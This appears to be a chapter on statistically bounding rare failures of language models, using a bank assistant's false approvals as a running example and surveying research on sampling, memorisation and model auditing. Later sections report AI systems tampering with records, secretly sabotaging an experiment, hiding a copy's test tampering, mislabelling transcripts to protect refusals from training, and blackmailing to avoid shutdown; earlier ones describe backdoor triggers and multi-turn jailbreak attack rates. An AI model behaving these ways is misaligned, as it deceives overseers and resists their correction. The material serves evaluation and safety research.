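Very different assistants can have the same rate of false approvals. Suppose assistant A gives a false approval whenever it receives one odd message, which one customer in a million sends, and never otherwise. Assistant B has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a false approval after any message. Honest customers face the same risk from both. But anyone who learns the odd message can get a false approval from A whenever they like, while no message works better than any other on B.

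### No failures in n trials

The simplest way to estimate the rate is to test n messages drawn at random from those that customers send. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false approvals is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 messages without a false approval, the bank can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. To get the bound down to one in a million, it needs three million messages without a failure.

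The messages must be independent draws from the distribution the bank wants to know about, and the judge must recognise failures. If the judge misses half of all false approvals, the bound doubles to 6/n.

The sample bound that Cheng and colleagues prove in *GenCtrl* extends this reasoning to several kinds of output at once:

1. A category of output with probability p escapes all m samples with probability (1 − p)^m.
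2. If there are N categories, the chance that at least one category this probable escapes is at most N(1 − p)^m.
3. This is no more than δ if m is at least ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p).

With two categories and 95% confidence, this gives the earlier figures of 368 conversations for a threshold of 0.01 and 3.7 million for one in a million. If the bank cares only about missing false approvals, not ordinary answers, N can be 1. The formula then reduces to the rule of three, and 299 conversations are enough for the threshold of 0.01.

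Cheng and colleagues also state that a target missing from the sample is unreachable with probability at least 1 − δ. Their theorem doesn't support this for targets with probability below p under the distribution the tester sampled from. Suppose the assistant has the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor described earlier. If no message in the 368 sampled conversations begins with that phrase, the conversations will look the same as they would without the backdoor. The bank would conclude that the sentence is unreachable, although one message produces it every time.

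The 95% means that an output whose probability is p would appear in a sample of this size at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that an output missing from the sample has a 95% chance of being unreachable. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't carry over to a different distribution of inputs.

Cheng and colleagues used the bound to test whether models are controllable, by sampling many opening texts and looking for outputs that the model could reach from nearly all of them. The results depended heavily on the task. When asked for an even or odd number, Qwen3-4B could reach both. SmolLM3-3B usually gave the kind of number requested, but failed the test because it didn't do so from enough of the opening texts. When asked for a sentence with a given average word length, Qwen3-4B covered only 7% of the range, compared with 61% for Gemma3-4B. The researchers conclude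 that controllability is fragile.

### Bounds for whole conversations

Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on conversations about 68 harmful goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime. For each goal, they generated 100 related but less harmful questions and defined several ways to draw a random sequence of them. They sampled 50 conversations for each goal and method. A conversation counted as a failure if GPT-4o judged that any response revealed the harmful information. They used the number of failures to compute a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate. The table gives the median intervals for the cybercrime goals.

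| How the questions are drawn | Nova Premier | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, sometimes with a known attack text added | 0–7.1% | 2.8–20.5% | 72.1–93.5% |
| Each related to the one before | 0.1–10.6% | 12.3–37.1% | 47.2–75.3% |
| The same, with the last one close to the harmful goal | 0.1–10.6% | 19.5–46.7% | 54.3–81.3% |
| Closer to the goal after an answer, further away after a refusal | 0–7.1% | 19.5–46.7% | 54.3–81.3% |

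Fifty conversations without a failure give a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 7.1% for the failure rate. The upper limit is higher than the 6% given by the rule of three because a two-sided interval allows for a 2.5% error at each end, which raises the 3 in the rule to about 3.7.

Wang and colleagues call these intervals certificates. They bound how often conversations drawn in a particular way fail, whereas certificates from randomised smoothing cover every input in a set. Both kinds hold only with a stated confidence. Random questions gave the lowest interval for Claude Sonnet 4 but the highest for DeepSeek-R1, so a tester can't assume that one way of drawing questions will be the worst for every model.

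### Estimating the probability of rare inputs

When failures are rare, estimating their probability by counting them takes millions of trials, so Wu and Hilton looked for methods that need fewer. They used small transformers with one, two or four layers, greedy decoding, and inputs made of random tokens, such as English words drawn according to their frequency. The target output was a single next token. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, then chose targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each method to about 65,000 runs, in which plain sampling would almost always fail to produce the target.

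Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which failures are more common, and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose one customer in a million asks the assistant to confirm a payment in rhyme, and the assistant gives a false approval only to these customers. The bank builds a test in which one message in ten is such a request. These messages are then 100,000 times as common as in real life, so each failure counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. If 1,000 test messages produce 100 failures, the estimated rate is

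100 × (1/100,000) / 1,000 = 1/1,000,000

In general, each failure on a message x is weighted by D(x)/Q(x), where Q is the distribution the test messages are drawn from. Wu and Hilton chose Q in two ways. One method uses gradients to find which tokens tend to raise the target's score at each position, and makes those tokens more common. It draws each token independently, so it can't favour particular combinations. The other method adapts the search method GCG into a random walk that changes one token at a time, which lets it favour combinations. The independent method did better on the one-layer model and the random walk on the four-layer model, probably because tokens interact more in larger models.

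Importance sampling still gives an estimate of zero if it finds no input that produces the target, whatever the target's true probability. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried activation extrapolation, which estimates the probability from the model's internal vectors and doesn't need to find such an input.

The main version of the method splits the model's last vector into two parts and treats them as independent. Suppose the assistant writes "approved" only when both parts have unusual values, and each part has an unusual value once in 1,000 runs. In 10,000 runs, each part will have an unusual value about ten times, but the two will probably never coincide. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 100 million combinations, of which about 10 × 10 = 100 produce "approved". This gives an estimated probability of one in a million from only 10,000 runs. If the two parts aren't independent,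 the estimate can be badly wrong.

Wu and Hilton scored the methods with the loss r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. On the four-layer model, the average loss was 1.48 for the random walk, 1.92 for the independent method and 2.16 for activation extrapolation. A constant estimate, chosen to minimize the loss, had an average loss of 2.62. Even the random walk did slightly worse than a method whose estimates were always ten times too high would have done.

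Wu and Hilton still see a reason to develop activation extrapolation. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that looks random, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, so importance sampling fails. But treating the code as random gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. This estimate would be the same whether or not any permitted input produces the code, so it doesn't show whether the code is reachable.

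### Reaching a rare event in stages

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* uses the same models and targets but divides a rare event into several more common ones. Its method, GA-AMLS, scores each internal vector by how far the target token leads or trails its strongest competitor. A score of zero or more means the model would output the target.

Suppose the scores for ordinary inputs are mostly around −12. The method finds the score that the top tenth of inputs reach, say −9, and discards the rest. It copies the inputs that remain, changes the copies slightly at random, and rejects changes that take them back below −9. It then finds the score that the top tenth of this new group reach, and continues. If it takes six stages to get to zero, the estimate is (1/10)^6, or one in a million. A modest sample is enough at each stage because a tenth of the inputs pass.

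The random changes have to keep the vectors realistic, so the method first fits a probability distribution to vectors from ordinary inputs. This distribution can give positive probability to vectors that no prompt produces, so GA-AMLS can estimate a positive probability for an unreachable token.

The researchers also scored the estimates with a different loss. Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, because their loss is infinite when an estimate is zero. A bank wouldn't know the true probabilities. The newer loss stays finite at zero, and it is a proper scoring rule, so a method gets its best expected score by reporting its actual estimate. A setting controls how much more the loss penalizes underestimates than overestimates.

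The best method depended on how the loss weighted overestimates and underestimates. When it treated them about equally, GA-AMLS did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates much more, activation extrapolation beat GA-AMLS because it tends to overestimate. A bank that mainly wants to avoid overlooking a danger might prefer activation extrapolation even where it is less accurate. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets.

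The measured values treated as true probabilities are uncertain for the rarest targets. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs about four times on average in 4.3 billion runs, so the standard error is almost half the measured value.

### Estimating the probability of a rare response

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measure how often a model responds harmfully to a fixed message. They sent each of 313 harmful requests to several open models 10,000 times. With greedy decoding, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 samples, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0% to 27%.

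These increases depend on a very accurate judge. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one false alarm in 10,000 samples.

To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling on the responses. They take the average internal vector for unsafe examples, subtract the average for safe ones, and add the difference to the model's internal vectors while it writes. This steers the model towards harmful responses. Each harmful response y from the steered model then counts as

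P(y) / Q(y)

where P(y) is its probability under the original model and Q(y) its probability under the steered one. Suppose the bank takes 500 samples from a steered version of its assistant, and 250 are false approvals. If the original assistant is on average 1/5,000 as likely to write them, the estimate is 250 × (1/5,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. Plain sampling would have only a 5% chance of seeing even one false approval in 500 responses. The propensity bound PRBO also uses a more willing model, but it gives a lower bound for training an investigator.

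Steering too hard makes the estimate unreliable. P(y)/Q(y) is a product of ratios, one for each token, so it can vary so much between long responses that a single response dominates the total. The researchers reduce this problem by blending the two models' token probabilities, or by returning to the original model after the first few tokens. They choose the settings automatically on a subset of the requests.

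The estimates generally agreed with those from plain sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Much smaller estimates are harder to check against plain sampling, since even a response with a probability of one in 10,000 appears on average only once in 10,000 samples. The method requires the model's weights. If the steered model rarely writes some kind of harmful response, a small sample will probably give too low an estimate.

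### Searching the responses to one message

In *LLM Jailbreak Oracle*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) consider the probability of single responses instead of the total probability. They ask whether, for a given prompt and decoding rule, any response that the judge counts as harmful has a probability above some threshold. The possible responses form a tree that branches at every token, so if the decoder chooses from ten tokens at each step, there are 10^20 possible responses of 20 tokens.

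As with searches over prompts, finding such a response shows that the answer is yes, at least according to the judge, but finding none doesn't show that it is no. Even when the answer is no, the total probability can be high. If the assistant gives a false approval 1% of the time, spread evenly over 10,000 wordings, each wording has a probability of only one in a million.

A complete search is sometimes possible. The probabilities of all openings of a given length add up to at most 1, so at most a million of them can have a probability of one in a million or more. A search can discard the rest, because adding tokens never makes a response more probable. At this threshold, the bank would have to keep at most 20 million openings for responses of up to 20 tokens, and searching them all would prove the answer for that message.

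This works less well for long responses. Lin and colleagues lower the threshold as responses get longer, since even an ordinary long response is improbable as an exact string. If each token has a probability of one half, a 40-token response has a probability of about one in a trillion, and as many as a trillion openings could be above a threshold that low.

### Forecasting the worst message

A bank that has tested a model on 1,000 messages may want to predict what will happen when customers send 100,000. Jones and colleagues, who defined the elicitation probability, use its largest values in a small test to forecast its largest value in a much bigger set.

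Their method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume a shape called the Gumbel and apply it to a score for each message:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

where p is the elicitation probability. For a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of the share of messages that score above ψ is a straight line:

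ln(share above ψ) = aψ + b

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line. Among n messages, about one should score in the top 1/n, so the forecast for the worst message is the score that a share 1/n of messages would reach or exceed. Converting this score back to a probability always gives a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose that, among the bank's 1,000 test messages, the tenth highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. From the top 1% of messages to the top 0.1%, the size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, or by a third. On a straight line, it falls by another third with every further tenfold increase in the number of messages. The forecast for the worst of 10,000 messages is therefore 10^−2.67, or about 0.2%, and for the worst of 100,000 it is 10^−1.78, or about 1.7%.

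Jones and colleagues tested this on several Claude models, using generated requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. They mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence for each substance, which takes a single run of the model.

| Forecast | Average error with the Gumbel method | Average error with a log-normal fit |
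|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a high threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from a test of 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1.7 means a factor of about 50. The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some of the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of thousands. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit, which uses all the test results instead of only the highest.

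In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues estimated each elicitation probability by sampling responses and checking for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5. Angell and colleagues' method could reduce the computation these estimates need. They also tested it on a set of reworded requests, where it used 30% of the set to accurately predict the worst of the rest.

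Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, and the forecasts are sensitive to which ten messages happen to score highest. The method also assumes that the worst messages follow the same pattern as those in the test. The backdoor phrase "Quartz ledger:" would break this assumption, because messages without the phrase might give no sign of the backdoor.

### Why these figures don't bound an adversary

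Every figure in this section applies either to inputs drawn from a stated distribution or to one fixed message. An attacker, however, can choose any message, including the rare one that always works on assistant A.

Small changes in wording can make a rare output much more likely. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful response was about one in a million. The worst of the 25 rewordings, which meant much the same, raised it to 19%. An attacker can also send the same message many times. If a message gets a false approval once in 1,000 responses on average, sending it 1,000 times gives a 63% chance of at least one.

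Even including an attacker in the distribution doesn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues adapt their conversations after refusals, but they use a fixed rule and a fixed list of questions. Jones and colleagues also don't test attackers who adjust their requests to the model.

Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input the model could receive, because ordinary test inputs would miss the failures of a model that behaves well only when it seems to be in a test. The estimates would then have to be accurate for extremely small probabilities. If the bank gave equal probability to all 10^4,699 possible messages of 1,000 tokens, a single message that produced a false approval would add only 10^−4,699 to the rate. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that low would take about three times as many samples as there are messages. If the rate were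 10^−20 with greedy decoding, about 10^4,679 messages would produce a false approval.

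## What does finding an eliciting input show?

An eliciting input proves that the target is reachable. If the bank claims that no customer message can make its assistant write "your transfer is approved", one message that does so refutes the claim, even if the message is strange and many others failed. The bank may also be able to conclude something about what the assistant knows or how it will treat ordinary customers, but that depends on the message.

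### Checking that the example works

To confirm that an input works, somebody has to run it under the stated decoding rule, because search software often uses a shortcut. It gives the model the prompt and the target together and checks that each target token is the most likely next one. In exact arithmetic, this is equivalent to greedy decoding. But real hardware rounds differently in the two cases, and a search that stops at its first success often stops where two tokens are nearly tied, where rounding can change which one the model picks. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, ran the published code for one search method 16 times. In 11 runs, the code reported success with a prompt that didn't make the model write the target.

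### When the input supplies the output

A "repeat after me" prompt shows only that the model can copy, but an input can also supply the output less obviously. Jiang and Haghtalab took 20 sentences from 2025 *New York Times* articles and searched for input embedding vectors that would make GPT-2, a model from 2019, produce them. The vectors didn't have to correspond to tokens. They used gradient descent to adjust the first vector until the model's output at that position matched the first word of the sentence, then did the same for each later position. This took about ten seconds per token and worked for all 20 sentences, the longest of which had 37 words.

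GPT-2 can't have learned these sentences. The same search also produced 25 strings of random words, some as long as 50 words, so the content must have come from the search. The search was given the target and could choose a separate vector of several hundred numbers for each output token. Specifying one token out of 50,000 takes about 16 bits, so each vector could easily encode its token.

Jiang and Haghtalab advise caution about inferring from an output that a model has absorbed private or copyrighted text, especially when the input is unusual. The advice is sound, but nobody could repeat this demonstration with a text prompt, because it can encode much less of the answer.

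### Comparing the prompt's length with the output's

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, use length to separate what the model has stored from what the prompt supplies. Their adversarial compression ratio is

(tokens in the output) / (tokens in the shortest prompt that elicits it)

They count a text from the training data as memorised if the ratio is above 1. For example, they found a four-token prompt for "To be or not to be, that is the question", which has 12 tokens with its full stop, so the ratio is at least 3. Their software starts by running the search method GCG on a five-token prompt. It shortens the prompt by one token after a success and lengthens it by five after a failure. The measured ratio is a lower bound because a shorter prompt may exist.

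A high ratio is informative because, by the earlier counting argument, short prompts can reach only a tiny fraction of longer strings. A string chosen in advance is very unlikely to be in that fraction unless the model is biased towards it. On the Pythia family of open models, the software never found a prompt shorter than the target when the target was a string of random tokens or a news sentence published after the models' training. For one model with 1.4 billion parameters, it found shorter prompts for almost half of a set of famous quotations.

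A model can favour a text that it hasn't memorised. "Count from 1 to 1000" is a short prompt with a very long output, and Schwarzschild and colleagues leave such cases aside. Cooper and colleagues object that ordinary sentences can pass the test too. They found a 22-token prompt that makes Llama 2 produce a 23-token remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson, who made it after a game in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. The ratio of target length to prompt length is 1.05. The prompt included several of the remark's words, such as "worst" and "scenario". Cooper and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to the prompt's length for each token it shares with the target. With a penalty of one token each, two shared tokens would be enough to reduce the ratio to 23/24.

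This isn't quite a counterexample to the original definition, which requires greedy decoding to produce the target. Cooper and colleagues required only an average probability of 0.9 per token, which guarantees the whole remark a probability of about 9% (0.9^23). Still, a ratio barely above 1 is weak evidence of memorisation.

Their own method is to run the same procedure on similar texts that the model can't have seen. Suppose the bank fears that its assistant has memorised a confidential sentence from the staff manual. Staff write 99 new sentences of similar style and length, run the same search for each, and record the highest probability it reaches. If the model had never seen the confidential sentence, that sentence would have at most a 1 in 100 chance of scoring above all the others. If the prompts just ask the model to repeat each sentence, all 100 will score about the same, and the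 comparison won't show whether the model memorised the confidential one.

Such comparisons are useful for ordinary prompts too. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2, a model with public training data, 50 tokens from a Wikipedia passage and checked whether it wrote the next ten exactly. It did so for 7.5% of the passages in its training data, but the same test would flag about 1.8% of passages written after its training. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation could therefore be ordinary prediction.

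Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) report a related experiment in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They deleted every exact copy of the texts that a model had reproduced from its training data, then trained a new model on the remaining data. The new model still reproduced about 40% of the deleted texts. Some of these had near-copies in the remaining data, and others followed simple patterns such as counting. A stricter filter that also deleted partial matches reduced the share to about 1%.

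### Four possible conclusions

A bank that has found an eliciting input might draw any of four conclusions about its assistant. Each depends on different features of the input.

| Conclusion | Length of the input | Realism | How far the input dictates the answer | Robustness to small changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can write the text | irrelevant | irrelevant | irrelevant | irrelevant if the example is reproducible |
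| It has the knowledge or skill | a short input has less room for the answer | matters little | matters most | makes a lucky guess less likely |
| It tends to act this way in ordinary use | should be a length customers write | matters most | customers rarely dictate the answer | other wordings should work too |
| It pursues an aim | matters little | a model may act differently if it recognises a test | an instruction could explain the behaviour | should survive irrelevant changes, but not the removal of the motive |

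To test whether the assistant knows something, the bank has to check who supplied the answer. Suppose the bank's secret threshold for fraud checks is £7,400, and a search finds a prompt that makes the assistant write "The limit is £7,400". If the searcher put £7,400 in the target, the same search could probably find a prompt for £3,100, so the assistant may not know the threshold. If the target was only "The limit is" and the assistant added the right amount, the prompt didn't supply it. The assistant might still have guessed, but this is less likely if other prompts produce the same amount. To test a skill, such as solving equations, the bank can use new problems whose answers the searcher doesn't know.

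A model can also have information that prompts rarely bring out. Cooper and colleagues gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 short passages from *The Da Vinci Code* and computed the probability that it would continue each one exactly as the novel does. They compared the results with those for a newer book by the same author and judged that the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel. But only 12.3% would be likely to appear within 100,000 attempts per passage.

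### From one example to ordinary use

If a search selects a message because a model fails on it, that failure is a poor guide to how often the model fails on other messages. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) look for bad behaviour by AI agents in simulated workplaces, then run each scenario 20 times per model. In one scenario, an agent works on the laptop of a founder who is hiding from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tampered with the company's records in 13 of 20 runs. In other runs, it refused to send a misleading notice or warned the investors without permission.

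The 65% rate applies to this scenario, not to company laptops in general. Lynch and colleagues warn that, as they developed each scenario, they often tailored its details to the models they were testing, so a low rate for another model might only mean that the scenario wasn't tailored to it.

Selection can also mislead people about causes. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem circular analysis. Suppose the bank tries 100 versions of a message from an angry customer, 20 times each, and every version has a true false-approval rate of 5%. There is about an 80% chance that at least one version will produce four or more false approvals, a rate of 20% or higher. If staff then make the customer calm in that version and test it again, the rate will probably fall back towards 5%. They might conclude that anger causes false approvals, although it made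 no difference.

The bank can avoid this by testing the angry and calm versions afresh, with the same number of runs for each. Järviniemi and colleagues had to adjust their scenarios to see any bad behaviour. They tested each adjustment on randomly chosen models and combinations of conditions, so that they wouldn't favour the conditions they meant to study.

Realism is hard to judge because a model may recognise a test. In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an AI experiment in 11 of 20 runs. It wrote that the situation might be a test in 12 of the 20 runs, and it sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8. Twenty runs are too few to show whether suspecting a test affected its behaviour.

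### Does the behaviour serve an aim?

Suppose a model interferes with its own shutdown in a scenario designed to elicit this behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the model might have a general tendency to preserve itself, or that a carefully designed scenario might push it into almost any behaviour. Researchers can help separate these explanations by removing only the threat to the model and measuring how the rate of interference changes.

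The bank could do the same with false approvals. Suppose the assistant announces an approval in 40% of conversations where the payments system reports "processed: stage 1 of 2". The rate stays at about 40% whether or not the customer threatens to complain, but falls to 1% when the status reads "not yet sent". The assistant is probably misreading the status rather than trying to placate customers, so the bank should change the wording of the status message.

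Lynch and colleagues used this approach to study how models label transcripts. Each transcript showed an AI refusing its operator's instruction on ethical grounds, for example because it would help a surveillance programme. The correct label was "non-compliant". When told that developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to discourage the behaviour shown in them in future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When told that developers would use transcripts labelled "compliant" for this purpose instead, it gave the wrong label 3.3% of the time. The transcripts and the correct label were the same in both cases, so difficulty in understanding them can't explain the difference. The difference is consistent with the model trying to protect the refusals from training, an aim that also appeared in some models' written reasoning.

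In a study by Aditya and Gerson, DeepSeek R1, an open model, took a maths test and found a note from an earlier copy of itself. In the note, the copy said it had made the test too easy, to prevent an accurate assessment of models for use in autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 answered no in 46.9% of runs. The rate fell to 7.4% when the note was changed to describe a human employee tampering with the test for the same reason. An objection to the weapons therefore doesn't fully explain R1's answers, and Aditya and Gerson conclude that it was mainly being consistent with its earlier copy.

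R1 evidently understood that the question covered the note. In a version run to check for confusion, the earlier copy had tampered with the test for fun, and R1 hid this in only 1 of 86 runs.

Changing one detail at a time can miss a cause. Aditya and Gerson asked another model, Kimi K2.5, to improve an email to investors in a company whose main client was using its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning about the monitoring. Moving the story to Sweden only lowered the rate to 59%. But after they removed several other reasons for a warning, the same move lowered it from 19% to 3%.

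*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of investigation with a system that finds unexpected behaviour and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. The system's report lists the supported and rejected causes, along with the edits used to test them and whether each edit changed the rate of the behaviour. One example shows that frequent behaviour need not look purposeful. A model explains a short program that picks a random number. With a minimum of 5 and a maximum of 10, the program returns numbers from 5 to 14. The model works through each step correctly, but then about 87% of the time it wrongly summarises the range as running from the minimum to the maximum.

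These methods have no known correct answers to check their results against. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on the same approach, accepts an explanation only when independent experiments agree on it. Even then, a model may have no stable aim and may just behave differently in different situations. Järviniemi and colleagues tested 23 models in 11 scenarios, varying 12 factors. Six were strategic, such as a threat to replace the model, and six were not, such as the date or an instruction to act independently. The two groups explained the bad behaviour about equally well.

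### How much do unnatural prompts reveal?

A gibberish prompt that makes a bank's assistant output "your transfer is approved" may be no evidence that customers will see false approvals. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that GCG can elicit any output if the prompt is allowed to be long enough, so finding this prompt may be no more informative than finding one that elicits a harmless sentence. The bank can check this by running the same search on harmless sentences of similar length and likelihood. If they are just as hard to elicit, the assistant has no special tendency to announce approvals, but its safety training also hasn't made the false approval any harder to reach. That matters if the input set includes attackers' prompts.

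Unnatural prompts can also reveal behaviour that training has only hidden. Other researchers had trained a version of Llama 2 to forget the Harry Potter books, and it no longer answered the usual questions about them. Schwarzschild and colleagues used gibberish that pushed the model towards an agreeable answer but contained no information about the correct one. The gibberish elicited 57% of the correct responses from the original model and 50% from the retrained one. The retrained model could also answer correctly when asked in Russian, so an ordinary user could reach the same knowledge without intending an attack.

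In my view the stronger reading depends on the second kind of evidence.

If a gibberish input elicits a behaviour, that is a good reason to look for readable messages that also elicit it, especially when the gibberish doesn't contain the output. It doesn't by itself show that customers will trigger the behaviour.

### Does repairing the known cases fix the others?

The Harry Potter example shows that repairing a model by training it to forget can work for the usual questions but few other prompts. Schwarzschild and colleagues found the same when they taught Phi-1.5, a small model, facts about invented authors and then trained it to forget some of them. After 16 steps of forgetting, the model no longer gave any of those answers word for word, but prompts shorter than the answers still elicited a considerable share of them.

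Training that explains why a behaviour is wrong may generalise better than training on examples alone. In earlier experiments, Claude models had blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. According to the technical blog ice-ice-bear (2026), training on examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios reduced the blackmail rate only from 22% to 15%, but the rate fell to 3% when Anthropic added reasoning about values to the same examples. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on this test, according to The Next Web (2026).

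The wrong labels came from later Claude models, so eliminating blackmail in the test didn't eliminate every way of acting against instructions. Lynch and colleagues had chosen transcripts about issues on which Claude models often take a moral stand, which makes this a hard test of the new training. In the scenario where Gemini secretly sabotaged an experiment, five Claude models did no secret sabotage in 100 runs, which is encouraging, but neither did two OpenAI models. Without results from a Claude model that didn't have the new training, nobody can tell whether that training made the difference.

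A repair can also replace one problem with another. Lynch and colleagues tightened the definition of "non-compliant" so that it clearly covered ethical refusals. Wrong labels from Claude Mythos Preview fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, but the model then failed to give a valid label 75.6% of the time, mostly because it refused. They consider a refusal acceptable because it doesn't mislead anyone, but the bank might be less satisfied with an assistant that avoided false approvals by refusing to discuss transfers.

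Developers can miss serious problems even after such repairs. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests did not reveal misalignment as severe as it later found. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the rules. It believes changes to its training explain a later improvement, and offers some evidence.

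The bank can test whether its repair generalises by keeping some of the known failures out of training. Suppose its search has found three kinds of message that often produce false approvals: questions about rent, requests for one-word answers, and messages in Spanish. The bank trains the assistant on only the first two. If false approvals fall from 40% to 1% on those but only to 30% on the Spanish messages, the assistant has mostly learned to handle the kinds of message it trained on. If they fall to 2% on the Spanish messages, the repair has generalised to at least one kind of message left out of training, and the bank can run a new search for kinds the first one missed.

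## What does failing to find an eliciting input show?

A failed search makes it less likely that an eliciting input exists. How much less depends on search power, the probability that the search would have found an eliciting input if there were one. Suppose a bank's testers spend a month trying to make its assistant write "your transfer is approved", and nothing works. The failure is fairly good evidence that no message would work if their methods would find a working message in eight out of ten assistants that have one, but weak evidence if they would find one in only three out of ten.

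### Updating on a failed search

Let π be the probability, before the search, that an eliciting input exists, and let s be the search power. The search can come back empty because an input exists and the testers missed it, which has probability π(1 − s), or because there is none, which has probability 1 − π. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an eliciting input exists after a failed search is

π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)]

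If the bank starts with even odds, π is 0.5. A failed search with a power of 0.8 then lowers the probability to 0.1/0.6, or 17%. A failed search with a power of 0.3 lowers it to 0.35/0.85, or 41%. If the search has no power, the probability stays at 50%, however long the testers worked.

Repeating a weak search helps only if the repeats can find inputs that earlier searches missed. Suppose an eliciting input has a 50% chance of existing, and each search has a power of 0.3, meaning a 30% chance of finding the input if it exists. Ten independent searches would all miss an existing input only 2.8% of the time, so ten failures would lower the probability that one exists to about 3%. But suppose the input, if it exists, is equally likely to be an ordinary question or a backdoor phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". Each search finds the question with probability 0.6 and never finds the phrase, so its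 power is still 0.3. Ten failures then almost rule out the question but not the phrase, and the probability that an eliciting input exists is still 33%.

### Measuring search power

The bank can estimate search power by planting behaviours in copies of the assistant and counting how many the testers find. It can't measure power on the assistant itself, because nobody knows whether there is anything to find. Staff might, for example, train 20 copies to give false approvals, each in response to a different kind of message, and hand them to testers who don't know which kinds. If the testers find 14, the estimated power is 70%. Even if they find all 20, the miss rate could be as high as about 15%, by the rule of three.

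The judge needs a similar check, because a search with a broken judge can find eliciting inputs and still report none. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) examines a program that scores AI agents by comparing the state they leave behind with the state a correct solution would produce. The program ran the correct solution and never undid its changes, so anyone who scored an agent after its session had ended was scoring the correct solution instead. To test how well their audit catches such faults, the researchers insert seven kinds of defect into a scoring program, one at a time. The bank could test its judge in a similar way, by adding known false approvals to the responses it reads.

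In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many responses, while others, such as a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts. The researchers trained each behaviour into four models in different ways, making 56 models in total.

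An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if a judge model rated any of the guesses correct. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. The table gives the success rates for ordinary chat and for some of the added tools.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
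|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus batches of conversations in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus batches of responses whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus reports from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to internal vectors meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

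The three best tools used another model to write 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent had to write those prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. The agent also sometimes misread the evidence it had. Petri's reports on one model described its growing enthusiasm over a conversation, but the agent took this for a habit of pleasing the user. Search power therefore depends on the whole procedure, including whoever interprets the results, and not only on the tool.

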